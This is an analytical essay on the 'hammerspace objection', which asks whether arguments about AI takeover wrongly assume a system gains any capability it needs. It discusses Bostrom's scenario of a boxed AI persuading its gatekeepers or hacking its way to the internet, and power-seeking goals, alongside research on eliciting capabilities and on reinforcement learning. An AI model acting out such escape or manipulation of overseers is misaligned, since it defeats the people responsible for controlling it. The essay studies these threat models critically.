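# The hammerspace objection: whether an AI system can be assumed to acquire capabilities it lacks

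## What the hammerspace objection says and which arguments it targets

The hammerspace objection criticizes a common kind of argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), in which a system escapes from confinement, outcompetes an industry, or invents a new technology, and has whatever ability it needs at every stage. Critics who raise the objection ask for evidence that each ability exists, that this particular system can acquire it, and that it can do so with the time and resources it has. Hopeful and alarming forecasts about AI alike often rely on abilities that no system had shown when the forecast was made, so it matters when such abilities can fairly be assumed.

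"Capability" means what a system can reliably do on a specified kind of task with specified tools, time and computing power. These qualifications matter because two people who disagree about whether an AI "can do chemistry" may agree about whether it can plan a particular synthesis in an hour using a textbook.

### The cartoon device

Hammerspace is the imaginary place from which cartoon characters pull any object they need. Characters in American cartoons of the 1940s constantly reached behind their backs for mallets, anvils, disguises and bombs. In Tex Avery's *What's Buzzin' Buzzard?* (1943), a starving vulture pulls a kitchen's worth of appliances out of the air to cook his friend. The name came decades later from fans of Japanese comics and animation in which an angry heroine produces an enormous mallet from nowhere to hit somebody with.

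Hammerspace holds every object a cartoon character might need, and the character finds the right one at once or within a few tries. This easy search is as unrealistic as the unlimited storage. Every useful algorithm exists, in a thin mathematical sense, somewhere in the space of possible programs, but we could know that and still have no idea how long a given system would take to find one.

"Hammerspace" is an informal label in AI debate with no traceable first use, and people make the objection without using it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers the reply that if a neural network is big enough, some possible circuit of that size must have the important parts of general intelligence. He answers that piles of steel aren't bridges by chance, and that the question is about the systems people are building, not the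 best possible circuit.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's superpowers

The oldest argument the objection targets is a few sentences in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this as the basic argument for expecting an explosion once machines overtake people.

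"All the intellectual activities" in Good's definition includes chemistry, persuasion and code-breaking, so a machine that meets the definition already has those capabilities, and the question of how it acquired them never arises. The definition is harmless in itself. The mistake is to build a system that is superb at some things, call it ultraintelligent because of them, and infer its other capabilities from the label. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a defence of Good, comes close to doing this openly. He says the one prerequisite for an explosion is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that understands its own design, and adds that the label "AGI" already implies this, since it means a system with all the forms of intelligence that humans have. He recognises that an AGI fit to do housework might be no use in an AGI laboratory, so he limits the argument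 to one that could hold a job there, and sets aside the question of how anyone would get it.

Good had a definite mechanism in mind for the first machine: vast artificial neural circuitry, based partly on a theory of the brain that he laid out. About the later ones he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Elsewhere he remarked that nobody needs to work out how such machines would communicate with one another, since the machines would suggest the method. His modesty is in a way correct, because nobody can describe an invention before someone makes it, but it leaves the argument without a mechanism from this point on. The argument's scope also widens here. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) begins with a machine that is good at designing machines and ends with people handing over "all the problems of science and technology".

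Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes what such a system could do in much more detail. Bostrom distrusts general scores. He writes that if we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and a critic raising the hammerspace objection could make the same point. He instead lists six strategically important tasks and calls sufficient excellence at any of them a superpower. The tasks are intelligence amplification (the AI improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

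Bostrom holds that a system with the intelligence amplification superpower could use it to acquire any of the other five on the list. With enough skill at it, he writes, a system can develop "new cognitive modules and skills as needed", including empathy and political acumen. The words "as needed" express the on-demand assumption, the premise that a sufficiently intelligent system will have a capability whenever it needs it. The assumption rests on a distinction that *Superintelligence 5*, another guide in the same series, summarises. Different forms of superintelligence have different "direct reach" because each is good at different tasks, but they have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually produce the others. The problem is that indirect reach does not measure how long this takes, so two systems can have the same indirect reach even if one needs an afternoon to develop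 a capability and the other needs a century.

Bostrom names a mechanism for acquiring missing capabilities, self-improvement, and he finds it conceivable that someone could build an AI with only one of the superpowers, brilliant at engineering and hopeless elsewhere. Settling whether self-improvement would produce the other five requires growth models and evidence, not just the definition. But his takeover story uses self-improvement to supply a capability the AI lacks. An AI on an isolated computer persuades its gatekeepers to give it an internet connection, or it hacks its way out. If it can do neither, it might first use intelligence amplification to become good enough at one or the other.

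Bostrom's defenders can fairly answer that a story with several routes is more plausible than a story with only one. How much more plausible depends on whether the routes all rely on the same earlier step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has five routes and each has a one-in-five chance of working. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five require the same earlier success at self-improvement, and that success has a one-in-five chance, the total can't exceed 20% however many routes there are. In Bostrom's outline the AI develops its other superpowers during the self-improvement phase, so the second calculation is closer to his case, though he allows that a system good at strategy might instead arrange for human programmers to do the improving.

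People also make the assumption in passing. In the comments on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person listed signs that AGI was getting nearer, including software that could handle ordinary language. Another replied that the absence of such software was not great evidence that AI was far off, because a "seed AI", a first system able to improve itself, might start without language and "add that functionality after a few iterations of other self-improvements". The second commenter was right not to treat the gap as permanent, but it was human engineers who closed it, by training networks on enormous quantities of text.

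By 2026 the usual version of Good's argument started with AI research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, describes a "natural inference" that superintelligence in every domain will arrive shortly after AI systems take over AI research. He calls it almost the default story of AI progress, and rejects it. Like Good's argument, the inference moves from a machine that is good at building machines to one that is good at everything else.

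### The inference and its missing premises

Put as steps, the reasoning is short.

1. The system is highly intelligent.
2. Capability C is possible.
3. C would serve the system's goal.
4. So the system will have C.

Step 4 doesn't follow. Part of the problem is that "intelligent" in step 1 can mean several things. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks and a measurable quantity along a single dimension. Under the first conception, step 1 already includes C whenever C is something humans can do, so the argument is sound but establishes nothing new. Under the second, a system can score very high and still lack C.

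"Possible" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that no law of physics forbids C, and even that needs checking case by case. *The Power of Intelligence* gives the example of chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until most predictions fail. More intelligence doesn't remove that limit, but it can still help, because a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting its path, and a superintelligence might do this better than people do. So "predicting the weather" could mean predicting its path, which may be impossible for anyone, or predicting its statistics, which is possible.

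Getting from the first three steps to the fourth requires at least four more premises. Here, C can stand for Bostrom's example of talking a gatekeeper into connecting an isolated computer to the internet.

An AI system can acquire a capability it lacks only if there is a method that would work. Gatekeepers can open connections, and people do persuade each other, but it doesn't follow that some sequence of words would persuade a particular gatekeeper, who may have orders and a colleague watching.

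The system then has to be able to find the method. If the right words exist, they are among vastly many wrong ones, and the system needs a way to narrow them down, such as a good model of the person or a record of what has worked on others.

The system also needs enough time and resources to carry out the search. The system in the box may get only three conversations before somebody switches it off. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which takes the danger from AI seriously, notes that besides skill at self-improvement, gaining capability can require computing power, other types of data, and trial and error, some of it at the pace of real-world feedback.

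Finally, the system has to be able to tell when it has succeeded, even when, for example, a gatekeeper might only be pretending to be persuaded. For many capabilities this is the hardest premise to justify, because a system that can't tell a working method from one that only seems to work may find the right answer and discard it.

A natural reply is that a wide enough gap in intelligence guarantees all four premises. Bostrom suggests that we think of a superintelligence as smart in the way an average human is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book *Superintelligence 8* quotes, asked whether the relation might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse. He pointed out that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. This shows only that more intelligence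 need not bring more power, and the human case shows that it sometimes does. A participant in the reading group's discussion wondered whether general intelligence explains the human case, since Bostrom himself credits the transmission of culture. If the participant is right, human capabilities came from a small advantage plus knowledge that took many generations to accumulate.

### Wanting a capability and being able to get it

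Arguments about AI risk often support step 3 with the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom defends in the same book. The thesis is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paper clips would both do better with more computing power, money and intelligence, so a wide range of systems would have reason to pursue them.

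If the thesis is true, it gives a reason to expect that a system would try to acquire C, but no information about whether the attempt would work. Similarly, more money would make nearly anyone's plans easier to carry out, which explains why people want money but not how any particular person would get some. Motive still matters, because a system that keeps trying will find more of the methods within its reach than one that never starts. But motive doesn't determine which methods are within reach.

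Carlsmith, who is himself worried about AI risk, makes the distinction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he calls the move from "seeks power" to "gets/keeps power" "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. An AI system that outperforms the best individual human workers, even by a wide margin, would not necessarily outperform the best human organisations using the best technology, which may include other AI systems.

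The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had attacked this style of reasoning, without the hammerspace label, in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. The text is on his website as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He sets out six premises that he thinks Bostrom needs, the last being that an AI will want to improve itself whatever its goals are, and then parodies the resulting argument. In the parody, engineers build a robot that tells jokes. It gets funnier, begins to help with its own redesign, and recompiles itself repeatedly over one weekend. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human who ever lived, and the researchers die laughing.

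The parody works because it lacks all four premises. Nobody knows whether a joke can be that funny. The robot had no audience in the building, so it is hard to see how it could have distinguished better jokes from worse ones.

Cegłowski concedes that minds far smarter than ours may be possible. He compares them to a motorcycle, which outruns a cheetah although no direct evolutionary path leads to motorcycles. Evolution first had to produce human beings, who then built them. The comparison supports Bostrom, as Cegłowski intends, but it also shows that whether something can exist is a different question from whether a given process can produce it, and how soon.

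His other arguments vary in quality. He points out that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not talk an unwilling cat into a carrier. This is a good example of a task that may be impossible to accomplish by talking, but people get cats into carriers every day by other methods, and an AI might have other methods too. His example of a brilliant roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft* is about motive, so it bears on instrumental convergence rather than ability. Another argument is dated. In 2016 he could say that neural networks offered no way to tweak them recursively, short of retraining on more data, but Reed, who is also a sceptic, takes it as given in 2026 that AI systems are starting to build themselves.

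### Two stronger claims that the objection does not need

Critics of AI forecasts have often gone further and claimed that machines can never do some particular thing. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which collects such objections and answers them, traces one back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Modern critics have claimed that only humans can have curiosity, imagination, wisdom or even humour. The paper's reply is that modern AI systems have produced numerous counterexamples. The hammerspace objection would have the same weakness if it rested on the claim that machines can never have C, and it doesn't need that claim. A critic can believe that machines will have C one day and still ask why this machine should have it at a particular time.

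The critic also doesn't have to deny that superintelligence is possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts a "no human ceiling" assumption, under which AI capabilities will not stop improving when they match those of the most capable human at a given task. The case for it is that human performance is already no meaningful limit on some well-defined tasks, and that there seems to be no principled reason for progress to stop at the human level. The critic can accept all of this, because the absence of a ceiling doesn't show that a given system has a given capability, let alone that it can acquire one halfway through a plan.

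In 2011, a commenter on lukeprog's post distinguished criticisms meant to show that an intelligence explosion is unlikely from criticisms that merely undermine the arguments for it. The hammerspace objection is the second kind. If it succeeds against an argument, the conclusion is again as likely as it was before anyone offered the argument, which may be quite likely.

Demski's side of the dialogue with Benson-Tilsen shows why it might be. He says somebody can always name another thing that AI systems lack, but he compares capability research to a game of whack-a-mole with unlimited retries, since developers who fail try again. They also don't have to develop every capability themselves, because systems that are good enough at the key parts of AI research could take over the work. Eric Drexler's essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also doesn't rely on a breakthrough in "self" improvement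 ("where is the self?"). It predicts that AI will speed up development of all kinds, including that of AI.

These are good reasons to expect that capabilities missing now will appear later, but they apply to a whole field, with its laboratories, budgets and years of repeated attempts. A system acting alone while it tries to escape confinement has few of those resources. Anyone who uses the field's record to argue that such a system will gain a capability needs to explain how it would get them.

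### Three ways of lacking a capability

The amount of evidence needed to assume a missing capability depends on how it is missing. For example, a woman might say nothing at a dinner where the other guests are speaking Portuguese.

Perhaps she grew up speaking it but hasn't spoken because she is shy or nobody has addressed her. Then the capability is latent, meaning she has it but isn't showing it. A direct question may be enough to bring it out, possibly within seconds.

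Suppose a dinner guest has never studied Portuguese. She could still learn it from courses, dictionaries and teachers, as millions of people have. Because these inputs are known, we can estimate roughly how many months and how much money she would need, and we can be confident that she won't learn it during the meal.

Now suppose her host shows her a tablet in an undeciphered script and asks her to read it aloud. No course teaches the script, so she would need a discovery. Nobody can tell her how long that will take or whether enough of the writing survives to decipher it. Even if she found the right reading, she might have no way to confirm it.

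The four missing premises matter to different degrees in each situation. The shy speaker has already found a method, so what remains is to get her to use it. For the beginner, the open questions are mostly about time and expense. For the woman with the tablet, all four premises are open. She is very clever, which is relevant but doesn't settle any of them.

An AI model that fails a task may need only a better prompt, or it may need training data that a company could buy or an algorithm that nobody has. These three cases look the same to an observer who sees only the failure.

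## Capabilities a model already has but does not show

The on-demand assumption is most plausible when a system, like the shy Portuguese speaker, already has the capability. Language models are often in this position because of how they are made. Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned from both expert proofs and careless homework, and it may continue a prompt in the style of either. A poor answer could mean that the model can't give a better one, or only that nothing in the prompt led it to do so. Elicitation means bringing out what the model can do.

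### From a better prompt to further training

The easiest method is to reword the request. For example, a model asked to reason step by step writes out intermediate results and can use them in what it writes next, whereas a model that answers at once has to do all the work before its first word. A few solved problems placed before the new one also help, by showing the model which task to do and what an answer should look like. Three solved equations can't teach much algebra, so if a failing model passes after seeing them, it probably already had most of the algebraic ability it needed.

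Tools are a less clear case. A calculator does arithmetic that the model might get wrong, and the model contributes the knowledge of when to use it and what to type in. Together they have a capability that the model alone lacks, but only if somebody supplies the calculator.

Developers can use more computing time per answer by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make many separate attempts and selecting one by majority vote or with a second model. They also write scaffolding, software that divides a task among copies of a model and carries notes between them. These methods give a model more chances to use the capabilities it has, but make it more expensive to run.

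Fine-tuning, or light further training, adjusts a model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) using a comparatively small set of examples. It can bring out capabilities the model already has, but it can also add new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making behaviours the model could already reach more likely from expanding the set it can reach. The training method doesn't determine which of these happens. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning, though known for discovering new behaviour, may only amplify what the model could already do.

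*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares these techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

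Step-by-step prompting gained more than 9 on many benchmarks and made each answer about ten times as expensive. Worked examples gained more than 26 on one set of language tasks and less on others. Having a second model rate 100 candidate answers and submit the best gained more than 26 on a maths benchmark, at 200 times the running cost. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced the largest gain, more than 3,900 at following instructions. It also gained more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but brought no improvement on many others. Such uneven gains suggest that the training removed a particular obstacle rather than making the model better overall.

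Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The computing used to train GPT-4 was estimated at the time to cost $50 million, so fine-tuning it would typically have cost less than $500,000, which many organisations could afford.

These figures describe an earlier generation of models, and Davidson and colleagues, who took them from other people's experiments, had little confidence in any single one. Later estimates are of a similar size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10 times as much training to match o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, on three science and maths tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run triple efficiency every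 year. But those improvements are the work of whole teams of developers over a year, so the estimate doesn't show what one system could elicit from itself in the middle of a task.

OpenAI produced o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether that kind of training adds capabilities or makes existing ones reliable.

### One try and 256 tries

Most of the evidence in that dispute uses a measure with the name pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one try, it fails with probability 1 − p. It fails k independent tries in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

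pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1% and k = 256, the chance of at least one success is about 92%, but an examiner who asks only once will almost always conclude that the model can't solve the problem. The chance falls to 23% with p = 0.1%, and to 0.03% with p at one in a million.

Without a limit on k, the number of tries, every capability would count as latent. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a strict sense no answer is missing. But a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would also eventually produce any given ten-token answer, after about 10⁵⁰ tries on average. Like hammerspace, that program can supply any answer, but finding a particular one is not easy. The word "latent" is useful only if it means that the answer turns up within a practical number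 of tries.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each training problem several times and a program checks each attempt, for example by comparing its answer with a known solution. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 10.2% of a held-out set of olympiad-level maths problems on its first try, and 28.3% after 450 steps of training. With 256 tries per problem, however, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained model 63.9%. Given enough tries at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, the base model solved 23 and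 the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the model better at finding some solutions it could already reach, but left it unable to find others.

Base models could have done well with many attempts per problem (large k) by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes get right without any reasoning, and the pattern held on the rest. They also read the model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school-maths problems it solved at all, and found at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of them. The results looked the same in programming, where guessing has almost no chance of passing every test.

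Distillation did add a new capability in the same study. This method trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger model, and a distilled model beat its base model at every number of tries. The new capability came from the stronger model, which already had it.

ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer than usual, argued that the reinforcement learning may have been too short. *BroRL* (2025), a follow-up, credits ProRL with showing that prolonged training can expand what a model is able to solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a similarly prolonged run, which used about 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The developers worked to stop the model from settling early on a narrow range of answers, and first-try scores rose by 14.7% on maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains can't settle the dispute,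 because both sides expect first-try scores to rise.

Wu and colleagues, who included four of ProRL's authors, then tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 tries per question. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model got 96% right on the first try and the base model 12%, but with 2,048 tries both reached 100%. Across all the benchmarks, prolonged training enabled the second version of the ProRL model to solve 48 questions that the base model never solved, but the trained model never solved 175 that the base model did.

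*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of reinforcement learning producing something new. Sun and colleagues took puzzles from an old browser game about sorting robots and rewrote them in their own programming notation, which no model could have seen in training. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, failed every puzzle in one family, with 128 tries at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and after this warm-up they switched back to pass or fail. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family, including puzzles it had not trained on.

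The failure of pass-or-fail training was predictable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that no method of this kind can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer, because there is no success to reinforce. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the same problem with four training methods. All of them stayed at zero on a task that the base model never solved, but succeeded when the base model could already solve the task about 20% of the time. Sun and colleagues overcame this problem because they had another source of information, the test cases, and 742 training puzzles to apply it to.

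### What decides the outcome

Later experiments have tested when each side is right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what data each was trained on. The models first learned arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve given enough tries. But reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, of 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on those and on problems of up to 20 operations. It also carried skills over well to a type of story setting that made up 1% of the original training data, but failed to do so when the setting made up 0.1% or less.

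Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling scores at large k can hide real gains. Training usually makes eight attempts at a problem. If even one succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't expand what the model is able to solve, but it keeps narrowing the range of answers the model gives. They found that during ordinary training the model began to solve a fair number of problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number of others. The base model may only have been unlucky on some of the newly solved problems, since a success rate of 0.1% produces no success in 256 tries 77% of the time. Luck less easily explains a second experiment, in which training only on problems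 with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Other work from 2026 suggests that small changes to a base model's output can recover much of the usual gain from training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained version of Qwen3-4B always began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the training's first-try gain on 120 AIME problems. Using the trained model's choice of token only where the two models' preferences differed, about 4% of the time, recovered 90.5%. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered its success rate from 10% to 4.5%. The rule did not reproduce the trained model's ability to check its work when a check was useful.

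Very small models show the same pattern on easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. Given up to 64 tries, the base model solved all of them. Much of the improvement from short training came from formatting the answer as the grader expected, although 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion parameters through training and found that its ability to detect planted reasoning mistakes, measured from its internal activity, was essentially unchanged.

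| Study | Model and test | First try, before and after | 256 tries, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.3% → 19.8% | 61.6% → 61.4% |
| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% |

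The first-try scores all rise, while the scores at 256 tries move by a few points in either direction. The drop on AIME 2025 is two problems out of 30. The averages also don't show how much a model's success rate varies from problem to problem. If Qwen3-4B had a 10.3% chance of solving each AIME problem, it would solve about 82% of them within 16 tries, but the base model solved 31%. It must have had a fairly good chance on a few problems and almost none on many.

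How rarely a model can show a behavior and still learn it through reinforcement learning depends partly on the training budget. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained tiny models on 9 million text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but a hammer is the better choice after the key has failed twice. When these games showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups of attempts learned to make it. When the games showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer. But with four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch. A run had even odds of learning the switch once it could expect about 35 groups of attempts in which the hammer worked. They calculate that for a switch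 ten times rarer than 1 in 232, even odds would take about 40 times the original budget.

If a capability is what a system can do reliably, a model that goes from 12% to 96% on graph colouring has gained one, even if it could already have produced every solution before training. In that sense, reinforcement learning plainly adds capabilities. But it needs some initial or partial success to build on, and it needs more tries when that success is rarer. Someone who assumes that a system will train itself into a missing capability should be able to say roughly how often the system already succeeds, at least partially.

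### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some research on larger models seemed to show that capabilities arrive without warning. If they do, it is hard to predict from a model's failures what the next model will be able to do. Wei and colleagues (2022), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), called abilities "emergent" if smaller models lack them and they appear suddenly once size or training compute crosses a threshold. On a typical emergent task, models performed no better than chance up to some scale and then improved sharply.

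Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness might come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, each token is right with the same probability independently of the others, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. At 50% accuracy per token, the whole answer is right about once in a thousand tries, which looks like inability. At 80% it is right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and at 95% it is right 60% of the time. A model could improve steadily from 50% to 95% per token while its exact-match score stayed near zero for a long time and then rose sharply. In many cases where researchers had claimed emergence, a smoother measure showed gradual improvement.

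Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into phonetic symbols, on which scores jumped even with partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in miniature models too, so a model doesn't have to be large to show them. The chest-and-key results are also hard to explain by scoring. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured the exact probability that a model would choose the hammer, yet of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them.

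Some capabilities that seemed to emerge as models grew may only have become easier to elicit. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports an argument that larger models are predictably better at using examples in a prompt, and that training in following instructions helps larger models more than smaller ones. On this view, models that reached a certain size became able to respond to the way researchers were prompting them.

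The ten-token arithmetic also helps with the dispute over reinforcement learning, because a chain of reasoning is like a long answer in which every part has to be right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this a multiplicative barrier, since the chance of success shrinks exponentially as the chain grows. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a 30-step problem 0.12% of the time, and would probably fail to solve it even in 256 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds 21% of the time. Reinforcement learning that produces this improvement need not teach the model any new kind of step. It can make familiar steps more reliable, so that the model solves a problem that had looked out of reach. Both sides could describe that result accurately, one as sharpening and the other as a new capability.

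Neither account of emergence gives much support to the assumption that an AI system can gain a capability whenever its plan requires one. If capabilities improve smoothly, a finer measure can show roughly how far off one is. If some jumps are real, we should expect new models to surprise us, but a system can't call up a capability on demand if that capability arrives unpredictably during training.

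### What a failed test can show

A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, and even many failures don't rule it out. After 128 independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to the prompt and tools the testers used. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, under which developers respond to dangerous capabilities before a model has fully shown them, in case somebody later finds a better way to bring them out. Testers have much stronger evidence that a capability is absent if it still doesn't appear after they try good prompts, suitable tools, long reasoning and some fine-tuning.

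Elicitation can't bring out a capability that training never produced. Rewording the request won't help the woman with the undeciphered tablet read it. When the small arithmetic models' training had included almost no examples of a setting, reinforcement learning couldn't make up for the gap. The models needed outside help, such as more data, a teacher or partial credit from a reliable test.

A capability that pass@k detects may still be hard to use, because the measure counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right, even when there is no way to tell which one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and search with a checker are most valuable near the edge of a model's ability, where right answers exist but are rare. Without a checker, much of that value disappears. On AIME 2024, the base model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied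 produced at least one right answer in 16 tries on 36.7% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on only 16.7%. In maths and programming, a program can often check the answers, though this takes extra computation.

Bostrom's isolated AI tries to persuade its gatekeeper to connect it to the internet. It might find out quickly whether an approach has worked, but it can't make 256 independent attempts, because the gatekeeper remembers the earlier ones. If each conversation had a 1% chance of success and the AI got three before somebody switched it off, its overall chance would be about 3%.

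## How far capability extends beyond training

A system can also gain a capability as a by-product of training for something else. A model might become good at persuading gatekeepers by learning from novels, sales manuals and forum arguments, even though nobody trained it to escape confinement. If skills carry over widely, AI systems will have many capabilities that their developers never aimed for, and the on-demand assumption will often be right.

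Generalisation, or doing well on cases that differ from the training cases, comes in degrees. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs will usually classify a new photograph of a cat correctly if it comes from the training distribution, meaning the same mix of animals, angles and lighting as the training photographs. Results get worse outside that mix. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training pictures included no such sofas.

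Chollet uses "local generalisation" to mean coping with variations that the training data covers densely. Broad generalisation would mean coping with unforeseen situations throughout one domain, as a household robot must to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation, which he attributes to humans and some animals, means coping with radically new situations using little or no new data. In his example of a Moon landing, a network that learned by trial might need tens of thousands or even millions of launches to find the right settings, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few. The on-demand assumption requires extreme generalisation, because a plan may call for anything.

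### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The no-free-lunch theorem for learning seems to prove that nothing can generalise to everything. According to the theorem, all learners do equally well on cases they haven't seen when their performance is averaged over every possible way those cases could turn out.

Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether the cap is red or brown, whether it has spots, and whether the stem has a ring. That makes eight kinds, each either edible or poisonous. A forager knows that three of the red kinds are poisonous and two of the brown kinds are edible, but doesn't know about the other red kind or the other two brown kinds.

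The obvious guess is that the red one is poisonous and the brown ones are edible. There are 2³ = 8 ways the three unknown kinds could turn out. The guess gets all three right in one of the eight, two right in three, one right in another three, and none right in the last. The average is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0) / 8 = 1.5 out of 3, or 50%. A forager who guesses the opposite also averages 50%, and so does one who flips a coin. Any guess about a single mushroom is right in four of the eight cases and wrong in the other four, so no method of guessing averages better than 50%.

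This result depends entirely on giving all eight possibilities equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the five known mushrooms are no guide to the other three. If instead there is a 50% chance that colour alone decides, and otherwise all eight possibilities are equally likely, the obvious guess scores 75% on average (half of 100% plus half of 50%) and the perverse one scores 25%.

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that beats chance in every conceivable world, but it doesn't limit how well a learner can do in ours, which is full of regularities. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls such theorems uninteresting as they stand, because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments, only in most. It also raises the possibility that some stronger restriction makes generalising very hard even in a world like ours. The theorem gives no evidence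 for or against this.

### The exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky

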